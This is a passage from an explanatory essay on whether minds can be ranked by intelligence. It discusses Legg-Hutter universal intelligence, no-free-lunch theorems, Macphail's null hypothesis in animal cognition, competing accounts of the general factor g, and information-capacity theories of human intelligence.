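Leike and Hutter agree that such machines are unnatural, but a natural one is hard to define. One could require that the machine and some standard machine can imitate each other with short programs, but then somebody has to choose the standard. So the proof shows that the formula doesn't determine which reference machines are sensible. It leaves open whether different sensible choices would lead to different rankings of a person and a chess computer.

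*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that, because simpler environments get more weight, an agent's score depends almost entirely on those with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. Skill at anything as complicated as running a hospital would hardly affect the score.

### No free lunch

One problem-solver can do better on average than another when some problems are more likely than others, although the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, seem to undermine any ranking. If a prize is equally likely to be in a red, green or blue box, a searcher who never opens the same box twice needs two openings on average, whatever order they choose. If the prize is in the red box half the time and in each of the others a quarter of the time, a searcher who starts with red needs 1.75 openings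 on average and one who leaves red until last needs 2.25.

The general result is about searching for good values of a function, such as the cheapest design among many. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact conditions. All search methods perform equally well on average over a finite set of problems if, and only if, every problem is equally likely and the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if shuffling the values of any problem in it always produces a problem that is also in the set. The three boxes meet this condition if each of the three can hold the prize, but not if the blue box is always empty.

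The no free lunch theorems have some odd consequences. Wolpert notes in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that when the goal is to find low ground, a method that always walks downhill loses to one that always walks uphill on as many landscapes as it wins.

Two recent papers use these theorems against the idea of general intelligence. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that defining artificial general intelligence as truly general conflicts with the theorems, since no single method is best for every problem. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that nobody can define "general learning" without first assuming which tasks are likely.

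That is correct, but it matters less than it may seem to, because the assumption that every function is equally likely is implausible. Under that assumption, nearly all the probability goes to functions that are almost random, as *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) explains. The value of such a function at one point is no guide to its value at the next, so nobody could learn anything useful from experience. Igel and Toussaint add that the kinds of problem that arise in practice are unlikely to be closed under permutation. The theorems therefore give no reason to think that humans and chimpanzees perform equally well on the problems either of them meets.

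They do imply that a ranking needs some assumption about which problems occur. Averaging over every possible assumption does not remove this need. Wolpert describes a further theorem showing that a method that does better under some probability distributions over problems must do correspondingly worse under the others.

### The case against a single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. But they argue that there is no correct way to divide goals and environments into types, let alone to weight the types. Someone could list the kinds of mental task, give each a weight, and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56. Someone else could use an equally plausible model and get a very different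 number.

They also think that people tend to pick tasks that suit humans. Humans can't detect electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and nearly all human plans would fail in the deep sea. Even among things humans do well, it is unclear what belongs on the scale. Recognising objects in a cluttered room requires very complex processing and may have little in common with solving verbal puzzles, but leaving vision out would omit a large part of human thinking.

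The choice of weights would hardly matter if mental abilities always went together as closely as lifting, boxing and wrestling do in Alexander's account of strength. Chilson and Schwitzgebel believe the connections are weak once we look beyond a single species. Language models can beat the average person on IQ tests, but the connection found in humans between puzzle-solving and other abilities may not exist in machines. Legg and Hutter observed in 2007 that a computer could get a respectable IQ score by using a collection of special programs for typical test questions, and still be nearly useless for anything else.

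This is a good argument against placing every mind on one line, but it does not rule out every comparison, and the paper does not claim that it does. The paper grants that chess machines are narrower than humans by almost any plausible measure.

### At least as good at everything

We can compare two systems without any weights if one does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. Mathematicians call this a partial order, because it ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. Suppose a program C scores 0.7 in the maze and 1 at cards. It equals B at cards and beats B in the maze, so its total is higher than B's for any positive weights. C and A are unranked, since A is better in the maze and C is better at cards.

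The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is close to a comparison of this kind. It describes a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote the definition as part of the view they reject, but one could check whether a system meets it domain by domain, without adding up scores across domains. They can still doubt that such a system will exist, because they expect humans to keep some advantages for as long as machines have a different design.

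The comparison works only for a limited set of tasks. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent outranks another in this way over all the environments a computer could simulate. If two agents differ, they would act differently in some situation. One can then define an environment that leads both agents to that situation, then rewards one agent's choice forever and never rewards the other's. A person therefore would not outrank a program that always repeats the same move if all these environments are counted.

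So the claim has to be that one system matches or beats another on every task *that matters*. Deciding which tasks matter also takes judgement, but it is less demanding than giving each task a weight. A gambler and a maze designer who disagree completely about how much cards matter can still agree that C is better than B.

One exception can undo such a ranking. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention a possible image-recognition program that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle. If recognising strawberries is on the list, this error would stop the program from outranking a child, even if it did better on every other picture. A less strict method is to check how far the weights can vary before the order changes. C's total is higher than A's unless the maze counts for more than three and a third times as much as the card game. Anyone who thinks the two matter about equally can therefore rank C above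 A.

### Macphail's null hypothesis

Even if one animal beats another on every test, the tests may not have measured intelligence. The psychologist Euan Macphail argued in *Vertebrate Intelligence* (1985) that researchers had not demonstrated any difference in intelligence among non-human vertebrates, so fish, pigeons, rats and monkeys might all be equally intelligent. He set humans apart, perhaps only because of language. His position became known as Macphail's null hypothesis. A null hypothesis is an assumption of no difference that researchers keep until the evidence rules it out.

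Macphail distinguished two sorts of difference between species. Two species differ in kind, or qualitatively, if one has a mental mechanism that the other lacks. They differ in degree, or quantitatively, if both have the mechanism but one uses it more efficiently, and so learns faster or ends up performing better.

His reason was that something else could account for each apparent difference. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, trace this idea to the psychologist M. E. Bitterman, who had found that fish did not improve at a task in which the rewarded choice keeps switching. Bitterman suggested in 1965 that the fish might be no less capable than other animals. They might have had trouble seeing the task or carrying it out, or they might not have been hungry enough or attracted to the reward. He called such features of a test contextual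 variables.

A contextual variable can also make an animal look more capable than it is. Some pigeons learned to match red with red and green with green, and then did reasonably well with yellow and blue. They may have been applying what they had already learned, without grasping the idea of "same", because pigeons tend to treat yellow as similar to red and blue as similar to green.

Macphail conceded that nobody could make a complete list of contextual variables. *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, by the psychologist Thomas Zentall, concludes that it may therefore be impossible to disprove Macphail's hypothesis. That is true if its defenders can always appeal to some unknown variable. But an explanation that cites a contextual variable should meet the same standards as one that cites intelligence. If the only evidence that a fish was unmotivated is that it failed, calling it unmotivated doesn't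 explain the failure. If the variable is hunger, an experimenter can feed the fish less and test it again.

### Varying the test

Researchers can test whether a contextual variable caused a failure by changing that variable and keeping the problem the same. Colombo and Scarf describe how this changed researchers' view of pigeons. In a matching task, an animal sees a sample picture and then has to choose the same picture from a pair. The experimenter then switches to new pictures to test whether the animal has learned a general rule. Monkeys and chimpanzees usually still matched correctly after the switch, but pigeons in most early studies did not.

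A later experiment required different groups of pigeons to peck the sample 0, 1, 10 or 20 times before the choice. Birds that had to peck it 0 or 1 times failed with new pictures, but those that had to peck it 10 or 20 times did about as well with new pictures as with old. This is probably because a pigeon prefers to memorise the whole display ("with this arrangement, peck left"), and having to peck the sample many times makes it treat the sample as a separate thing.

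Colombo and his colleagues were then surprised when their own pigeons failed despite pecking 20 times. They had trained the birds with two pictures, which allow only four arrangements, whereas the earlier experiment had used three, which allow twelve. With three pictures and 20 pecks, their pigeons did as well as monkeys. Both species failed when the new pictures were two unfamiliar shapes.

A test of memory for order went much the same way. Pigeons that had learned to peck five items in a fixed sequence seemed not to know the order of the middle items when shown them in pairs. The standard test suddenly replaced the full sequence with a mix of all possible pairs. When Colombo and Scarf taught pigeons a four-item sequence and mixed the middle pair into ordinary trials, all four birds did very well. This shows that the birds knew the order, but it doesn't show that they use it as monkeys do.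 Monkeys take longer to respond to items further along the list, as if they were running through it from the beginning, but pigeons in the earlier tests did not slow down in this way.

Colombo and Scarf conclude that Macphail was right about differences in kind and wrong about differences in degree. Monkeys pass the matching test after one response to the sample and training with two pictures, while pigeons need 20 pecks and three pictures. They think the main difference in intelligence between animals is how carefully an experimenter has to arrange the test. This is plausible if the care required reflects how flexibly an animal uses what it knows. But the extra pecks may only make a pigeon look at the sample, in which case they compensate for a difference in attention to the display, not in reasoning.

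Another method is to keep the materials, movements and rewards the same and make only the problem harder. An animal that passes the easy version can evidently see the objects, make the response and want the food. The psychologist Roger Thomas recommended this method in *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis*, a 1987 reply to Macphail. He had given rats 300 problems in which they had to pick the odd object out, with five trials per problem. They chose at random on the first trial of each new problem but did better than chance on the second. They could evidently tell the objects apart and quickly learn which one earned the reward, but they showed no sign of knowing in advance that the odd object would earn it. A journal rejected the study, and Thomas thought its negative result counted against it. If journals seldom publish studies in which animals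 fail, evidence that could refute Macphail will be hard to find.

Bastos and Taylor (2020) make the strongest use of such comparisons in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*. Several mammal species can find food after watching it move from one hiding place to another, but fail when it moves inside a container and they have to work out where it was left. Great apes, parrots and members of the crow family can do both. Poor eyesight or low motivation can't easily explain the failures, because the same animals passed the easier task.

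On a test of memory for places, birds that store food did better than related birds that do not, but the two groups did about the same on a test with colours. If the birds that do not store food had been generally less motivated, they should have scored lower on both tests.

Bastos and Taylor also argue from evolutionary distance. Distant relatives perceive the world differently, so contextual variables should be harder to control when comparing them. If only these variables mattered, the most distantly related species should differ most in their scores. But apes resemble parrots and crows on several tasks that lemurs or doves fail. This argument is weaker than the comparisons between easy and hard versions of a task, because distant relatives can also share contextual advantages. For example, apes and parrots both handle objects a great deal, which might help them with any test that uses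 cups and containers.

Giving every species the same test does not solve the problem either. A study of 36 species measured self-control by moving food, in full view, from a place where the animal had found it before to a new one. New Caledonian crows did badly at this task until they had practice in following human hands, and then performed about as well as great apes. Their low scores at first reflected inexperience with hands rather than a lack of self-control.

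### Counting dots

The most precise evidence against Macphail comes from judgements of number. *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* (Nieder, 2020) compares people, rhesus monkeys and carrion crows on nearly the same task. The subject sees a group of dots, waits briefly, and responds when another group with the same number appears. The experimenters varied the size and density of the dots so that only their number reliably indicated a match.

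The Weber fraction measures accuracy. It is the smallest difference between two numbers, in proportion to their size, that the subject can detect half the time. A smaller fraction means finer judgement.

| Task | People | Monkeys | Crows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small groups of dots (2 to 5) | – | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Large groups of dots (4 to 30) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.42 |
| Dots flashed one at a time (1 to 4) | – | 0.31 | 0.59 |

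Nieder concludes that the null hypothesis is untenable. The monkeys were more accurate in all three comparisons, and the matched conditions make many contextual explanations less likely. But each comparison involved only two monkeys and two crows, and the statistical tests treated the different numbers of dots, not the animals, as the cases. The results are good evidence that these crows were less accurate than these monkeys, but weaker evidence about the two species. Nieder also accepts that the largest gap may be partly due to the test, because the crows' version with large groups used numbers further apart and required less fine judgements.

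Nieder also claims a difference in kind, because only some primates and birds have shown that they can recognise any given number on demand. But he says that nobody has trained rodents and many other vertebrates to do this, so it is not known whether they can. In *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, their introduction to the collection that includes Nieder's paper, Colombo, Scarf and Zentall (2021) report that virtually all the papers found no differences in kind, while most accepted differences in degree. They even list Nieder's paper as support for the first finding.

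The 20 human adults, who saw the dots too briefly to count them, were exactly as accurate as the two monkeys, but this doesn't mean that people and monkeys are equally intelligent. Similarly, the crows' larger fractions show a probable difference in one ability, but can't show by themselves that crows are less intelligent than monkeys.

### Comparisons that remain

The safest comparisons concern a single ability. Great apes can follow a hidden object in ways that lemurs cannot. Lemurs succeed when the object's movements are visible, so poor eyesight or indifference to food is unlikely to explain their failure. The gap needs an explanation whether or not apes are more intelligent in general.

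To claim more broadly that one mind is more intelligent than another, we need either a list of tasks on which it never does worse or an advantage that remains when the tasks are weighted very differently. Humans rank above chimpanzees on almost any weighting that gives some importance to mathematics, medicine and engineering, even if chimpanzees do better at a few tasks. Contextual variables such as the reward may well distort the results of a particular laboratory test, but they could not plausibly explain why humans design bridges and chimpanzees do not. Two language models can be ranked in the same way if one does at least as well on every kind of problem that their users care about. If each does better on some kinds, the ranking depends on how much a particular user cares about each kind.

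Comparisons within a species need the same care. Bastos and Taylor describe a study in which 200 pheasant chicks each tried three foraging problems. No chick was consistently better than the others, and differences on any one problem were most likely due to motivation. Even if the same chicks had done best on all three, the experimenters would have had to check that those chicks were not simply the hungriest.

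## The general factor in human test scores

Unlike the pheasant chicks, people who do well on one mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as rotating shapes in the head. The psychologist Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904, and hundreds of studies have found it since. Psychologists call the positive correlations among all the tests the positive manifold. Spearman summarised them with a general factor, or g, on which each person has a single score. Psychologists still disagree about whether a higher g is why one person outperforms another.

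### From a table of correlations to g

Troche, von Gugelberg and colleagues (2021), in *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g*, analysed the results of 18 short tests taken by 228 adults aged 18 to 30. They combined the results into three scores, which correlated as follows.

| | Reasoning | Speed | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 1 | 0.588 | 0.517 |
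| Speed | 0.588 | 1 | 0.515 |
| Memory | 0.517 | 0.515 | 1 |

Factor analysis estimates an unmeasured variable that would reproduce such a table. A test's correlation with that variable is its loading. If two tests have nothing in common except the factor, their correlation equals the product of their loadings. Here, loadings of 0.768 for reasoning, 0.765 for speed and 0.673 for memory fit exactly. For reasoning and speed, for example, the product is 0.768 × 0.765 = 0.588. The square of a loading gives the proportion of a test's variance that it shares with the factor, which is 59 per cent for reasoning and speed and 45 per cent for memory. In large, varied batteries, g usually accounts for 40 or 50 per cent of the total variance.

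Three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations, so the perfect fit is no evidence that the three scores share a single cause. With four tests, four loadings have to reproduce six correlations, so the model can fail, and with real test batteries it does. For example, vocabulary and reading comprehension correlate more strongly than their loadings on g imply. Psychologists therefore add narrower factors, such as verbal and spatial ability. These factors also correlate with one another, and in many models g summarises those correlations.

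Kovacs and Conway (2016) stress in *Process Overlap Theory* that g follows algebraically from the positive manifold, the pattern of positive correlations among all the tests. If every correlation in a table is positive, one can extract a general factor that correlates positively with every test, so finding g adds nothing to the discovery that the tests correlate. The general factor also depends on differences between people. Kovacs and Conway remark that the last survivor of a meteor strike would still be able to reason and remember but would not have g.

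### Cause or index

A reflective variable causes the scores that measure it. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) uses temperature as an example. Readings from a set of poor thermometers, taken in many places, will correlate because temperature affects them all. A formative variable is an index built from the scores, like an economic index that combines prices or company results. It doesn't cause the scores, just as a rise in a price index doesn't make bread more expensive.

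"She outscored him because her g is higher" is a causal explanation only if g is reflective. If g is formative, the explanation is circular, because it only restates that she tends to do better. Kovacs and Conway (2019) take the formative view and interpret IQ as an index of specific abilities, with no underlying general ability.

The statistics cannot settle this, because a table of positive correlations can arise in at least four ways.

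### One underlying cause

The simplest explanation is that people differ in one thing that affects every test. Spearman thought of it as mental energy. Arthur Jensen, the best-known defender of g in the late twentieth century, proposed that it was the speed of mental operations, and Hans Eysenck proposed that it was how efficiently nerves transmit signals. Jensen denied that g was a mental process like memory or perception. He thought of it as more like a fast chip in a chess computer, which speeds up the search and the table look-ups without being part of the program.

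A cause of this kind has to be measurable without giving anyone an intelligence test, and so far the candidates are weak. The condition of the brain's white matter, the fibres that connect its regions, explains about 10 per cent of the variance in g. Performance on very simple tasks, such as pressing a button when a light comes on, seldom correlates with IQ above 0.30. According to a review by Douglas Detterman, such tasks correlate with g but not with one another, which would be surprising if they all correlated with g for the same reason.

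Kovacs and Conway also argue from brain damage. Some patients lose spatial abilities but keep verbal ones, and others show the opposite pattern, so people can't be using the same ability for both. This is a good argument against a general problem-solving organ. It is much weaker against Jensen's idea, because slow processing and the loss of a particular ability are different faults, and a person can have either without the other. Kovacs and Conway accept that g theorists can attribute such losses to specific abilities.

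Brain scans are harder to explain with a single cause. The g factors from two varied test batteries are statistically almost identical, yet the brain regions associated with them depend on which tests the batteries contained. If g reflected a single property of the brain, it ought to show up in the same place, or equally everywhere, whichever tests the experimenter picked.

### Thomson's hundred processes

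Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that tests can correlate when they have no single cause in common. Suppose every mind has 100 processes, and a person's strength in one doesn't predict their strength in any other. Each test draws on 50 of the processes, picked at random, and a person's score is the total strength of those 50.

Each process in the first test has an even chance of being in the second, so two tests share 25 on average. The shared processes add the same amount to both scores, while the remaining 25 in each test add unrelated amounts. If people vary equally in every process, the shared ones account for half the variance of each score, and the correlation is 25/50 = 0.5. The overlap varies by chance, but nearly all pairs of tests will share between 20 and 30 processes and so correlate between 0.4 and 0.6.

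An analyst who knew only the scores would find a strong general factor. Each test would load on it at about 0.71, the square root of one half, and the factor would account for about half the variance, much as in real batteries. Tests that draw on more processes would have higher loadings. A test that used 80 would load at 0.89, and one that used 20 would load at 0.45. Similarly, in real batteries, repeating digits backwards has a higher loading than repeating them forwards.

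In this model a person's g is just the average strength of all 100 processes. Someone with a high g will beat most people on most tests, but two people with the same g may be strong in different processes. One person outscores another on a particular test because of how they differ in the 50 processes it uses. Later statistical work, which Kovacs and Conway cite, proved that no analysis of the correlations can distinguish a sampling model like Thomson's from a model with one cause.

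Jensen and Eysenck objected to Thomson's model because the correlations between tests do not match how much their processes seem to overlap. Repeating digits forwards and backwards should involve nearly the same processes, but the two often correlate only modestly, while searching a display and searching one's memory seem unrelated but sometimes correlate highly. Brain damage can also destroy one skill and spare the rest, which is odd if every test uses a random half of the mind. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that these findings are robust. Even so, the model has a serious weakness as an explanation, because nobody can list the processes, and so any correlation can be attributed to shared processes after the fact.

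### Process overlap

Kovacs and Conway propose that the processes tests share are mainly executive ones, which keep a goal in mind, switch between rules and suppress tempting wrong answers. In one of their examples, the test-taker must choose the next number after 2, 4, 8 from 9, 12, 14 and 20. Most people think of 16 at once and have to discard it before they can see that the gaps between the numbers grow by two, which gives 14. A puzzle about words or shapes can require the same kind of suppression. Tests from different fields only need to share some executive processes, and no single process has to occur in every test.

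They also replace Thomson's addition with multiplication. In his model, strength in one process makes up for weakness in another. In theirs, this happens only within a field such as spatial or verbal thinking. Across fields, a person has to get past each part of a problem separately:

> chance of solving the problem = chance of passing the executive part × chance of passing the spatial part × …

Suppose two people have chances of 0.5 and 0.9 of passing the spatial part of a puzzle. If both have a 0.95 chance of passing the executive part, they will solve 47.5 and 85.5 per cent of such puzzles, a gap of 38 percentage points. If both have only a 0.2 chance, they will solve 10 and 18 per cent, a gap of 8 points. So where executive failures are common, specific talents affect scores less, and different tests should correlate more closely. This fits the finding, which goes back to Spearman, that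 g accounts for more of the variance among people of lower ability.

Some of the best evidence for executive failures comes from experiments by John Duncan and his colleagues. People watched two streams of letters and digits and read aloud the letters on one side. Near the end, a plus or minus sign told them which side to watch from then on. Some ignored it, although they could repeat the instruction afterwards. This "goal neglect" rarely occurred among people who scored above average on a test of fluid reasoning (reasoning about unfamiliar problems), but almost everyone who scored more than one standard deviation below average showed it. When the experimenters pointed out the errors after each trial, the same people performed normally.

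The prompts are close to an intervention in Woodward's sense. They gave the low scorers a reminder of the goal, which they apparently lacked, and the gap on that task closed. Nobody has shown that reminders would close the gap on vocabulary or mental rotation, so the experiment supports an executive cause for the gap on that task rather than for the whole positive manifold.

Brain damage also suggests several such causes. In a study of patients, losing tissue in certain frontal and parietal regions was associated with 6.5 times the drop in fluid IQ associated with losing the same amount elsewhere in the brain, and each region contributed separately. Burgoyne and colleagues (2022) compare process overlap with a rival theory based on executive attention. They regard g by itself as a statistical description and think a psychological explanation has to identify the processes underneath it.

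### Mutualism

Abilities might also correlate because they help one another grow. A child with a large vocabulary can follow more explanations and so learns to reason better, and a child who reasons well can work out more new words. Van der Maas and his colleagues call this mutualism, and they borrowed its mathematics from models of species that benefit from each other's presence:

> dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ, summed over every other ability j

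- **xᵢ** is the current level of ability i, and **dxᵢ/dt** is how fast it is growing.
- **aᵢ** sets its speed of growth.
- **Kᵢ** is the level it would reach without help, which depends on genes and environment.
- **Mᵢⱼ** is how much ability j helps ability i.

Growth stops when each ability equals its own limit plus what the other abilities add to it, or xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ. For example, two invented people, Ruth and Tom, each have two abilities, and each ability adds 0.25 times its own level to the other.

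| | Vocabulary limit | Reasoning limit | Final vocabulary | Final reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 15 | 10 | 18.7 | 14.7 |
| Tom | 10 | 10 | 13.3 | 13.3 |

Although both people have the same limit for reasoning, Ruth ends up better at it because her vocabulary grew further and helped her reasoning grow. In a large population where the limits for vocabulary and reasoning were unrelated and varied equally, the final abilities would correlate at 0.47. g would appear in these people's scores even though they share no common process and do not differ in any general ability. If all abilities help one another equally, the model implies the same table of correlations as a single factor with equal loadings. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* notes that the help can also be weak, patchy or one-sided.

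Unlike the other accounts, mutualism makes a prediction about growth, namely that people who are better at one ability will gain more in others. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (2017) tested 785 people aged 14 to 25, and tested 566 of them again about a year and a half later. Those with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than a model in which g drove both. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) found the same in 227 children aged 6 to 8, and showed by simulation that data of this kind could have favoured the other models.

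The results give some support to mutualism but do not establish it, because the studies did not experimentally change anyone's vocabulary. Children who already know more words might make faster progress in reasoning because they attend a good school. Gilles Gignac has also objected that g is about as strong at age 3 as it is later, whereas correlations that arise from growth should start low and rise. Van der Maas and Kan have disputed his premises.

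A training trial would be a more direct test. Protzko (2016) points out that experiments meant to raise intelligence, usually by training speed or working memory, can also show how abilities depend on one another. If only one underlying cause links the tests, teaching people words should not change their reasoning. Mutualism predicts that their reasoning will improve later. On the process overlap account, training should carry over to other fields only if it strengthens an executive process. Van der Maas and colleagues acknowledge that in development such carry-over is often weak and confined to related abilities, so it matters to them that their model works even when the links are weak.

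### Differences between people and causes within a person

Even if g is a real cause of differences between people, it may not be a cause of what any one person does. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) imagine Einstein continuing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, holds them in memory, tries some rules, sees that each number is the sum of the two before it, and writes 13. This explanation of his answer includes perception, memory and insight, but not general intelligence.

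Borsboom and colleagues accept that differences in a latent variable (one inferred from scores, like g) can cause people's scores to differ, but they deny that this makes Einstein's g a cause of his answers. One of their reasons is that a cause must vary with its effect, while the standard model treats each person's g as a constant. That reason alone is not convincing, because on Woodward's account something that never changes can still be a cause if changing it would have changed the effect.

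Their better reason is that it is unclear what changing Einstein's g would involve. "If Einstein had been shorter, he could not have reached the top shelf" is clear, because a shorter Einstein would be in the same position as any other short man. Suppose, though, that John and Peter have equal g and both fail a problem, John because he forgets the pattern and Peter because he can't picture the rotation. If Einstein had their level of g, we still wouldn't know which weakness he had. Peter Molenaar and his colleagues simulated people whose abilities were organised differently, with one factor in some and two or more in others. A model with one or two factors still fitted the whole group very well. A single factor in a group's scores is therefore compatible with almost any organisation of abilities within its members.

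The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected in 2015. He argued that under Judea Pearl's theory of causation, a variable can be a cause in a population only if it is a cause in some part of that population, which he took to mean in at least one person. So if differences in g cause differences in scores, there must be someone whose score would change if an experimenter changed their intelligence.

Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, answered that a person's g is only a position relative to other people. If John's g is 1, he is above 84 per cent of the population. An experimenter could lower it to 0 by damaging his brain or by raising everyone else's average by one standard deviation. Either change would lower his test score if the score is also measured against the average. Similarly, Vincenzo Nibali won the yellow jersey in the 2014 Tour de France because he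 finished first, but he could have lost it either by riding more slowly or because somebody else rode faster. Smoking is different because changing other people cannot turn John into a non-smoker.

This answer removes the contradiction from the 2003 position, but Borsboom doesn't find the purely relative reading plausible, and says that a search for "genes for intelligence" would hardly make sense under it. If John's g can fall while nothing about John changes, his g cannot be what enables him to solve a problem. To explain why John solves it and Peter doesn't, we have to cite something like Peter's difficulty with rotation.

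### Attempts to separate the accounts

Troche and colleagues looked for the overlapping processes directly. They gave 228 adults three reaction-time tasks, each in easier and harder versions. In one, participants had to ignore distracting arrows (selective attention). In another, they waited for a particular letter in a long series (sustained attention), and in the third, they chose between up to four keys (speed of decision). The researchers separated the extra time the harder versions took from each person's basic speed.

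People with a higher g slowed down less on all three tasks, with correlations of 0.34, 0.25 and 0.29. The part that the three task measures shared explained about a quarter of the variance in g, and no single task added anything to that. This is evidence against the view that g is a sum of separate executive processes, since each kind of attention should then explain a part of g that the others do not. Differences in attention also did not explain the links between particular abilities. After the researchers removed what all three abilities shared, memory and speed still correlated at 0.31, and controlling for all three task measures only reduced this to 0.28.

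This counts against process overlap, but Troche and colleagues think it would be premature to reject the theory. They measured only two kinds of attention and used reaction times, while Kovacs and Conway emphasise errors. The result doesn't establish a single cause either. Troche and colleagues suggest that harder tasks may involve more processes, all of which depend on some general condition of the brain. That explanation combines Thomson's idea with Jensen's.

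Genetic data can also help test whether g is a single cause or an index. Genes should influence the tests through g if it is a single cause, but through the separate abilities if g is only their total. Earlier genetic studies mostly favoured the single-cause model. *Evidence that Phenotypic g is Both Formative and Reflective* (Woodley of Menie, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and Fuerst, 2025) compared the two models in three American datasets and one British one. It used polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants associated with education or mental ability. A model with both kinds of path fitted best in all four datasets, and between 31 and 81 per cent of the genetic influence on the tests passed through g.

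They conclude that g is both reflective and formative. It is hard to see how one variable could be both, since an index cannot cause the scores it is calculated from. A more cautious reading is that some genetic variants affect scores on all the tests and others affect only a few. The effects on all the tests might come from a feature of the brain such as its white matter, but mutualism could also produce them, because a gene that helped vocabulary would eventually help reasoning as the child grew. The best-fitting model also contains all the paths of the other two, so it had to fit at least as closely, although the comparison penalised extra complexity.

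### The defence of g

*Getting Spearman off the skyhook*, a 2016 reply to Kovacs and Conway by Ian Deary and other *g* theorists, questions whether processes inferred from mental tests correspond to anything in the brain, and so whether they can explain much. "Inhibition" inferred from performance on tests of inhibition is no better identified than *g*. The objection is fair, and it applies even more to Thomson's processes. Deary and his colleagues also suggest a compromise, in which the positive manifold may be formative in biology and is probably reflective in psychology. That is, many unrelated features of a brain might combine to determine how well it works, which might then affect performance on every test.

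Others rely on what g predicts. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* reports that g predicts school achievement, job performance, income, health and even how long people live. Gottfredson, in *g Theory*, recalls that her fellow sociologists in the 1970s thought IQ predicted success only because it passed on the social advantages of a person's parents, and that she was sceptical. But even if IQ scores do measure something about the person, they may measure a collection of abilities rather than a single one. Socioeconomic status, an index of income, education and occupation, predicts health and school results quite well without being a single thing. A measure can also predict an outcome without causing it, as a falling barometer predicts storms.

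The strongest argument for a common cause is that we should expect brains to differ in some general respects, since nutrition, disease, sleep and the condition of nerve fibres affect many regions at once. Each of these is a real cause of differences in scores if changing it changes people's scores, and it could operate alongside overlapping processes and mutual help. But the known causes of this kind explain only a modest part of g, so for now, knowing that someone has a higher g helps us predict that she will do better on the next test but does little to explain why.

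### Other populations and other species

Even if g, white matter, or executive control explained every difference in scores within one population, it might explain none of the difference between that population and another. Lewontin illustrated this in 1970 with two handfuls of seed from the same genetically varied sack. A gardener sows one in rich soil and the other in poor soil, and keeps conditions identical within each plot. The differences in height within each plot are then entirely genetic, because nothing else varies there, but the difference in average height between the plots comes entirely from the soil.

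Average scores on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of reasoning with abstract patterns, have risen by as much as 15 IQ points in a generation, while scores on vocabulary and mental arithmetic rose by only 2 or 3 points in half a century. Gains this uneven don't look like a rise in one general ability. Genes also cannot have changed enough in that time to account for such gains, however much they contribute to differences among people born in the same year.

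A cause that everyone shares adds nothing to the variance in scores, as with the invented programs that all had the same memory. Kovacs and Conway give the example of colour vision. Some puzzles require it, but it explains none of the differences among people with normal sight. So if all healthy humans have some capacity that chimpanzees lack, factor analysis of human scores will not detect it, even if it is the main reason humans outperform chimpanzees. Whatever makes one person better than another at number series may also be trivial compared with the difference between the species.

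Researchers have also looked for a general factor across species. Fernandes and colleagues (2014) found that primate species that do well on one measure of ability tend to do well on others, and that species differ most on the measures with the highest loadings on this shared factor. Burkart and colleagues (2017) reviewed the evidence for general factors in animals, both among individuals of one species and between species. If the pattern holds, some species are easier to rank, because there are fewer pairs in which each species is better than the other at something. It does not show that the factor across species has the same cause as g in humans, because the factor across species is calculated from species averages and g from the scores of individual people. Positive correlations between measures guarantee a general factor in other primates as they do in people, and larger brains, longer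 childhoods or more dexterous hands could each produce one.

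## Capacity: more memory, more neurons, faster learning

Bigger brains are one of the oldest explanations of why some species do better than others on a wide range of tests. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, make this idea more precise. They argue that humans surpass other primates because of a general increase in information capacity, which they define as how much information a mind can store and pass between its parts per unit of time.

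Cantlon and Piantadosi offer this as an alternative to theories that credit one special ability, such as grammar or understanding what others are thinking. No such ability could easily explain all the others, and humans also beat other primates at plain memory and simple learning, where grammar should be of little use. They make no claim about why one person is more intelligent than another. The increase they describe is a genetic change that humans share, so a factor analysis of human scores would not detect it.

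### From more neurons to longer rules

The proposed chain of causes begins before birth. The human cortex, the brain's outer layer, produces neurons for longer than the cortex of other primates, and Cantlon and Piantadosi think this makes it denser and able to carry more information. A mind with more capacity can then hold more items at once and notice patterns that appear only across several of them. Nobody can tell from A, B, A that AB will repeat, because the repetition needs a fourth letter. The analogy "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" also has four parts to compare.

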